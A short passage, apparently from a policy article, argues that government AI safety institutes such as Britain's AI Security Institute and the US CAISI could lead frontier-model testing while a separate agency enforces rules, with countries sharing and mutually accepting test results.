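Government safety institutes could also lead. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models, and they can use classified information about threats that might never be available to a private body. Thomas would draw on CAISI's expertise but create a separate agency to supervise the industry, partly to preserve CAISI's existing role. That division is sensible because developers may share more with an institute that can't punish them, and an institute that also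 enforced the rules might be reluctant to admit that its own test had missed something. Institutes in several countries could develop tests together and accept one another's results, while each government decided for itself how much risk to allow.
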